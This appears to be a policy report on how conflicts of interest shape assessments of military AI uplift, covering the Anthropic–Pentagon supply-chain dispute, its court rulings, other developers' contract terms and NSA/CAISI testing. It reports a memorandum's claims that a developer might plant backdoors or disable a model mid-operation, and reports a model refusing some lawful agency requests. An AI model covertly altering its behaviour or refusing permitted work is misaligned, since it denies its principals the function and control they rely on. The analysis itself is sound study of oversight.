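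Broader surveys of medical research have reported similar findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27 per cent more often than other studies and favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results. Standard checks of a study's methods did not explain the difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

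The choice of comparison can also make a product look better than it is. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A developer that compares its new model with its previous model, or with officers who have no AI, similarly avoids comparison with a rival product.

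The evidence from finance is a better guide to whether a developer would understate a danger, because it concerns safety ratings. Until 1974, investors paid S&P for its bond ratings, while Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P also began to charge issuers. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. The rise occurred only among bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

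The closest parallel to a defence contract comes from India, where credit rating agencies had to disclose what issuers paid them for consulting and other services on top of the rating fee. *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Becker and Baghai, 2018) found that an agency paid for other services rated the client 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than agencies that were not, and that ratings were higher the more the client paid for those services. A developer that assesses its own models already has a conflict of interest, as does an agency paid by the issuers it rates, and a defence contract adds a second one.

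Effects this modest are hard to detect in a single trial. If a model raises the share of workable plans by 15 percentage points, and the developer's report inflates that gain by 49 per cent, as in the psychiatric trials, the reported gain would be about 22 points. A trial with 50 officers per group has a margin of error of about 19 points, so nobody could detect the extra seven points from one report. Oostrom needed many trials of the same drugs to find the effect, and Jiang and colleagues needed two agencies rating the same bonds. No comparable set of trials exists for military uplift.

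The comparison is weaker in other respects. The drug trials mostly show that companies exaggerate benefits, which corresponds to what a developer tells its buyer. Cochrane had only four papers on harms, and their pooled result was too uncertain to show a difference. Bond ratings do concern risk, but the agencies were rating other organisations' debt, so they were more independent than a developer assessing its own model. The evidence from medicine and finance makes some bias likely and suggests where to look for it, but it does not show how large the bias in an AI developer's report would be.

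### The case for the insider

The counterargument is that a developer with defence contracts can assess military uplift better than one without them. It learns which tasks officers find difficult, can ask users what went wrong, and may receive the realistic data that Anthropic's September 2026 tests lacked. The Federal Acquisition Regulation similarly allows for development work usually going to the firms with the most advanced experience.

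Credit ratings also provide some evidence for this side. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch to charging issuers but reached a more favourable conclusion. Agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than those that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The study attributes this to companies telling an agency more once they have a contract with it, which would mean that S&P's higher ratings reflected better information.

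Anthropic's conduct also counts against the view that a developer always biases its judgement to suit a defence customer. While it had a Pentagon agreement, Anthropic held to its position on autonomous weapons and gave up further business over it.

However, a rating agency can become both better informed about a client and more lenient towards it, and either can lead to the same favourable rating. Becker and Baghai distinguished between the two by looking at later defaults. If the agencies had given their consulting clients higher ratings because they knew them better, those clients should have defaulted no more often than other companies with the same rating. They defaulted much more often, and the difference was larger for clients that had paid more. The two findings can both be right, since a fee for the rating itself may bring the agency information while a side contract makes it lenient.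 A defence contract is more like the side contract, but it also gives the developer information about the military uplift it is supposed to assess. Consulting fees in India apparently brought the agencies no comparable information about credit risk.

The knowledge a developer gains from the Pentagon helps the public only if the developer can publish it, and much of it will be secret. The Pentagon is better placed to find out whether a developer's assessment reflects better knowledge or leniency towards a customer. It could record each company's risk forecast before a model's release and compare it a year later with what the model did. After a few years, officials would know which companies tended to overstate or understate risk, and whether this changed when a contract came up for renewal.

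## What happened when a developer tried to restrict military use

During talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic insisted on prohibiting two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In lethal autonomous warfare, a model identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike by itself.

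Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, found that the Pentagon's version of the usage policy had always contained both conditions (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also found that by January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, so Anthropic had already permitted a good deal of military work.

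Dario Amodei explained the conditions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he raised a concern about rights, arguing that AI had changed what a government could do with data on Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more than its user intended. Amodei presented both arguments as knowledge of how the models behave rather than a judgement on military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

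### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. From then on, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a department-wide rule.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the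 first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a post the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it had six months to stop. Hegseth then announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, although Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

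Michael then wrote a four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, which was the only risk analysis behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that new versions could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's demands in the negotiations, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a conversation in which one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

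### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more broadly. Any legal challenge under it must go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws define a supply-chain risk similarly, but two differences in wording mattered.

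| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Interim decision | 26 March: Judge Lin blocks the government's measures | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
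| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

### The California case

Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the status quo from before Trump's and Hegseth's posts. In *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she concluded that the measures were probably unlawful and were doing the company irreparable harm. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers lawfully.

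By then the government's lawyers were describing a much narrower restriction than the one Hegseth had announced. As *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* recounts, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Under an ordinary licence, a contractor could even use it to write software for a national security system. They later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But he had not withdrawn the order, and a contractor reading his post in March could not have known that it had no legal basis.

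Lin's final ruling is dated 27 August, and *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported it the next day. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress had written that law against covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract.

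The government's technical case had also narrowed during the lawsuit. In mid-March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from updates. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

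Lin concluded that the lack of trust came largely from Anthropic's public criticism, so the measures amounted to retaliation against speech protected by the First Amendment. She relied on the officials' own words, including Hegseth's complaint of "arrogance", and on their conduct afterwards. Michael kept negotiating with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat, and by April government agencies, reportedly including the NSA, were starting to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

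One procedural fault resembles the conflicts of interest that procurement rules try to prevent. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment of Anthropic came from Michael, who was negotiating the company's contract at the time. He said his office had taken over such assessments in a reorganisation, but nobody had changed the regulation. An official who wants a supplier to give way has a reason to find its refusal dangerous. Developers have a similar incentive to judge their own models safe when they want a contract.

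Although Anthropic won on other points, Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

The case also gives a rough idea of what refusing the Pentagon's terms could cost a company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high estimate, but even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. A supplier deciding whether to resist therefore stands to lose much more money from other customers leaving than from losing the contract.

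### The Washington case

The appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In its order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

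Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing on 19 May. This was an early sign that the opacity of AI models would count in the Pentagon's favour. Whitford (2026) also reported, in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the Pentagon's conduct was "spectacular overreach".

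The panel ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Rao joined. He began with the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Section 4713 covers any person who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas saw no requirement of a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

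This reading also answered the argument that Anthropic has no kill switch, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones "trapped in amber". Katsas accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic altogether instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. He found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and responded before Hegseth turned it down on 3 June. On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

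Two incidents supported the claim that Claude might not perform when needed, and neither was very alarming. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and Lin recorded that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The second incident was the conversation about an operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic put before the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. An officer planning the next operation might still have wondered whether a future objection would also be resolved.

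Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. On her reading, the law would not apply to an honest supplier that enforces limits it has disclosed. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

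The two rulings do not contradict each other on the definitions. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. They differ more sharply over why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing criticism, while Katsas found that it was responding to the rejected term. This is partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which contain most of the angry language, while the Washington court was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713. The facts allow both motives. Anthropic had kept its two conditions for a long time without trouble, which suggests that the publicity mattered, but it would probably have avoided the dispute by accepting the Pentagon's terms in January.

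On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* lists the former CIA director Leon Panetta among those supporting the request. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records point to a narrower purpose.

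The full court had not announced whether it would take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favourable to the executive. Meanwhile, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713, but Lin's ruling protects it from the wider boycott.

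### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that Anthropic's executives lack the authority to set rules for the military. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the laws of war and surveillance, and judges can enforce those laws, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own conditions to the law, soldiers would have to fight by several sets of rules, written by people who bear no responsibility for the result. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 he understood Anthropic's leaders to mean that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander under missile attack would want to depend on that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy itself, but when the need is urgent, a limit on use can have the same effect as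 a veto.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system on which operations already depend. This fits the facts quite well, since Claude had been the first frontier model on the classified networks and was built into other contractors' software. The developer also has influence beyond the contract, because it decides what each new version will do and the customer cannot identify those decisions by inspecting the weights.

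That last point, though, applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, as the government's concession about black boxes implies. Replacing one closed model with another therefore does little to reduce the danger. A military that worries about what suppliers train into their models should test them more thoroughly, hold the weights itself or avoid relying on any one company.

The case for Anthropic is that a company that thinks its product will fail at a task should be free to say so and refuse to sell it for that purpose, and the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth himself pointed out that the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while both restrictions were in force. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic told the California court that the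 principles at stake affect every federal contractor "whose views the government dislikes".

Punishing such a company also affects what developers will tell the government in future. Anthropic's account of where Claude fails was the kind of information that the 2025 agreements asked developers to provide. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of these systems. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

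The arguments support the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude much better than its decision to call Anthropic a security risk. A military may reasonably insist on a supplier that accepts its terms. The Pentagon could have switched to one by ending the agreement and accepting Amodei's offer of an orderly handover. The government replied that this would not have removed Claude from subcontractors' products, but Michael's memorandum did not mention that problem, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with it.

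### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon's other suppliers accepted lawful-use clauses, with limits that vary in wording and in how much control the developer keeps.

| Developer | Permitted uses | Stated limits | Control over safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (rejected offer) | Nearly all lawful uses | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Trains each version, no access once deployed |
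| OpenAI (27 February 2026) | Any lawful purpose | No mass domestic surveillance, no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Claims "full discretion" and runs its own classifiers |
| Google (April 2026) | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Must help adjust filters on request |
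| xAI (about February 2026) | Any purpose the Pentagon "deems" lawful | None made public | Not public |

The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits but punished Anthropic over its own, although both sets cover the same two subjects. They differ in what they allow when the law doesn't address a use. If no law or policy requires human control of a weapon, OpenAI's clause permits what Anthropic's condition would have prohibited.

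Surveillance raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records, shopping histories and public posts, and asks a model to combine them into a profile of every adult in a city. Each purchase may be legal, and the law may not address the combination because no agency has had enough analysts to attempt it. Amodei had this gap in mind. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, but if the contract defines that term by existing law, the gap remains. Under xAI's reported wording, the developer has even less basis to object, because the Pentagon also decides what counts as lawful.

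In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day it signed the deal he had refused, which is a reason to give his judgment somewhat less weight. The contract's limits would be a real restriction if a court accepted OpenAI's argument that later changes in law or policy cannot loosen them. OpenAI also relies on classifiers it runs itself, but redactions in the contract hide whether the Pentagon may overrule them.

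Michael's memorandum described a supplier that could change how its system behaves in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could not do that, but OpenAI's description of its own arrangement comes much closer. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked a lawful military request, the company would be denying the system's function, as the D.C. Circuit interpreted those words. Yet the Pentagon seems willing to tolerate this power in a supplier that has accepted its terms. OpenAI's limits would be properly tested only if it used this power against the Pentagon's wishes, and no such case is public.

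### Refusing because of a measured uplift

Anthropic did not base either of its conditions on a measurement of military uplift. The condition on autonomous weapons was based on the assumption that Claude was not good enough, so the case for it would weaken as the models improved, and a trial showing a large and dependable gain would remove much of that case. The condition on surveillance, by contrast, was based on the assumption that AI was already too good at assembling scattered data. This is a claim about uplift, but Anthropic gave no figure for how much more an agency could learn about Americans with Claude than with its existing software.

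The Pentagon may have had better numbers. Evidence in the California case shows that it and its cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts resembling real tasks and compare the answers with those from other models and from people. This is close to the comparison needed to measure uplift. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests and learns only what the Pentagon chooses to share.

A good measurement of military uplift would probably not have changed the outcome in Washington. Suppose a developer found that its next model doubled the number of workable strike plans a headquarters could produce, and thought it too dangerous to supply without limits. The developer could publish the finding, and both courts regard a company's statements about AI risk as protected speech. But if it wrote a limit into the contract or trained the model to refuse such work, the finding would only explain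 its reason for doing so, which does not matter under the majority's reading. The secretary would still have to determine in writing that excluding the developer was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was available, but the Washington judges did not examine that determination very closely in the case before them.

Refusing to supply the model at all would be legally safer, although Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a developer may not always be able to refuse. Refusal would also reduce military capability by less than the developer might hope, because the Pentagon could use a rival's model. If Claude raised the share of workable plans by 15 percentage points and a rival's model raised it by 12, Anthropic's refusal would lower that share by three points, and only until the rival caught up.

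## Government testers that also use the models

A developer without access to classified networks knows only what its customer tells it about how a model performs there. Government testers are better placed to assess this because they hold security clearances, can test models on real tasks and have no model to sell. In the United States, however, some work for agencies that want to use the models in their own operations.

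### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

The main civilian tester is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. President Trump had just made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

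CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so refusals seldom distort the results.

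Evaluators from other agencies can join these tests. They also give feedback through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce that CAISI chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 included the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and two parts of the Pentagon (the NSA and the CDAO). The CDAO was the buyer in the four 2025 agreements, so it also helps look for dangers in its own suppliers' models.

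### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian agency that defends government and commercial networks) 60 days to set up a new testing process. They had to consult NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

A developer training a model that seems unusually good at breaking into computers can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials run the model through a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that outsiders cannot see. The NSA director then decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon. The director does not have to consult the Commerce Department. Officials share the assessment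 with the developer "as appropriate", so the company may never learn how its model scored.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. The public may get the model later than the partners do, so the government's lead over the public could be considerably longer than 30 days.

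The order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence, and a developer can refuse to hand over its model. But it cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, points out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but Trump called off the signing. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the order's shorter window would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

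In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. The order is a little ambiguous on this point. It tells several agencies to determine the threshold and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both.

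### Tests of conventional military uplift

The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even if it doubled the number of workable strike plans a headquarters could write.

ExploitBench, a public cyber test, gives some idea of what such a benchmark measures. It records how far a model gets through the steps needed for a working attack on a piece of software. In NIST's published results, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, better than any downloadable model available in June. The score measures the model's capability but doesn't show how much uplift it gives hackers.

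Official programmes differ in whether they mention conventional forces at all.

| Programme | What it covers | Conventional military capability |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's unclassified evaluations | "Demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical ones | Not named |
| TRAINS | Nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure, "conventional military capabilities" | Named, but no results are public |
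| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Outside the benchmark |
| Test methods ordered in June 2026 for defence and intelligence agencies | Whether AI systems work as required | Military systems, but no requirement to measure uplift |

TRAINS is the only one of these testers with an explicit remit, and its legal footing has become less certain. The taskforce helped implement a 2024 presidential memorandum. In May 2026, NIST described TRAINS as still expanding, but the next month Trump replaced the memorandum and its "associated guidance". No official test of conventional military uplift is public, though the taskforce could have tested conventional capabilities in secret.

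CAISI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, would probably allow such a test, since the words "such as" leave its list of risks open. The government has so far put other subjects first, including chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which CAISI developed with the testing company Scale AI. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous.

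Scale's researchers wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, but the accuracy figures can't show that without a score for novices without a model. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could repeat the exercise in "any domains that they care about". A version that tested military planning would still need officers for comparison, and someone in government would have to ask for it.

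NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift. A common method would make it harder for testers to choose a baseline that suits them, but it would not require anyone to test military planning.

### The NSA as a user

The NSA collects foreign communications and protects American military networks, and it wants AI for both jobs. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government system or receiving a model for security tests. Kosiba did not say which he meant. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that David Imbordino, the agency's head of cybersecurity,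 has described a more routine use, sorting intercepted data, a task that now takes analysts days or weeks.

The NSA already has Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company initially withheld from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The New York Times, as relayed by Defense One, reported that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The Financial Times reported that the agency was also using the model for offensive operations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model, though it was unclear whether they took part in live operations.

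The two reports may describe different stages of the same work, because an agency usually looks for a way into a network before deciding whether to use it. If Anthropic's engineers have adapted the model, tests of the ordinary version may no longer show what the NSA's version can do.

The NSA has also come close to measuring uplift. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the agency ran Mythos on Microsoft software and compared the process with the other tools it uses, and that the model's speed and efficiency impressed the testers. The agency's existing tools are the right baseline, but no figures are public.

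This happened while the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The NSA obtained exceptions. Two sources told Axios that CISA, the civilian agency responsible for protecting banks and power plants, had no access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, although other agencies were using it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a second presidential document from June, adds to the pressure to adopt models quickly. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff wide access to the leading frontier models "without delay". It gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties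 but drops the earlier requirements for several layers of review before deployment.

The memorandum still calls for testing and for systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and it proposes a test range for national security uses if Congress provides the money. The Pentagon, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard test methods within 120 days, the same deadline as for the new purchasing procedures. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of White House AI policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The intelligence agencies now have a large say in how the government tests AI, what it buys and its wider AI policy.

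### Biases in both directions

No public evidence shows that the NSA has distorted a test. Its interests do not all favour the same result, so readers who know only that the tester also uses the model cannot tell which way to adjust a score.

An agency that wants every model has a reason to set a low threshold, because each covered model can bring up to 30 days of early access. Setting it low for that reason would overstate the danger. The agency may also have a reason to understate the danger if a frightening result could lead to restrictions on its own tools. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, during a dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models. An official who remembered this might be more cautious about reporting danger in the next report.

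When the Pentagon tests a model for its own use, the more likely bias is towards quick clearance. A tester who asks for another month holds up a system that the president wants in service without delay. Thirty days would be enough to run an automated benchmark many times, but hardly enough to recruit, train and test the roughly 340 officers needed to reliably detect a 15-point gain in workable plans.

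Secrecy can hide any of these biases. The NSA has a sound reason not to publish exactly which attacks a model can carry out, since other states would learn from it. But the same secrecy would also hide a badly designed test or a threshold that officials had moved for convenience.

The choice of early users creates a more direct conflict. Suppose a new model can find flaws in software that runs both foreign military networks and American hospitals. Software makers with access to the model would start repairing the flaws, so the NSA gains most if few others have the model, while hospitals gain most if those companies get it immediately. The executive order gives the government a part in choosing the trusted partners and the NSA a part in designing the process. The order's stated purpose is defence, and the developer also has a say, but the order sets no public criteria for the choice.

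### The precedent of software flaws

The American government has faced a similar conflict for years. When an intelligence agency finds an unknown flaw in common software, it can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign systems.

The White House published the rules for this decision, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the CIA. The NSA runs the board's secretariat but does not decide alone. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage the flaw could do and how valuable it is for intelligence. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason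 to keep the flaw secret, and the board has to reconsider the flaws it does not disclose.

A case that predates these rules most clearly shows the benefit of an outside check. For years, the NSA used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, without telling Microsoft about the flaw. It warned the company in early 2017, after its hacking tools were stolen. Criminals and foreign states then used EternalBlue, including in the WannaCry attack that disrupted hospitals across England that May.

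Executive Order 14409 has fewer safeguards than the process for flaws. One official designates models after consulting others who have no vote. The criteria are secret, and the order has no presumption in favour of sharing a finding and does not require anyone to review it later. A model differs from a flaw because its developer already knows about it and will usually release it. The government's decision is therefore more about how long it keeps an advantage, and with whom it shares it, than about whether the public ever finds out.

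Models like Mythos also strain the older process. The NSA announced in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say how long it had used them first. At that rate, an agency that found 100 flaws a year would keep nine. If a model helped it find 1,000, it would keep 90, and the board would have ten times as many cases to judge. Keeping a flaw would also become riskier as rivals gained similar models that could find it too.

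The executive order creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to find and confirm flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury leads it and consults the NSA and CISA. The order does not specify how the clearinghouse relates to the older process, or whether the NSA must submit flaws to either when it finds them during its 30 days with a new model.

### The case for the NSA

Few other organisations could run the cyber tests as well as the NSA. It employs people who break into defended networks, and it knows from intelligence what foreign hackers can already do. That knowledge provides a baseline for measuring uplift. Without it, a civilian evaluator might be alarmed by a model that carries out an attack Russian hackers mastered years ago, or miss the importance of one that solves a problem nobody had solved before.

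The NSA can also test a model against real military networks, which neither CAISI nor a developer could do without its help. Because its analysts use the models at work, they can notice strengths and failures that no benchmark would reveal. Unlike a developer, the agency has no shares to sell and no release schedule that depends on a model looking safe.

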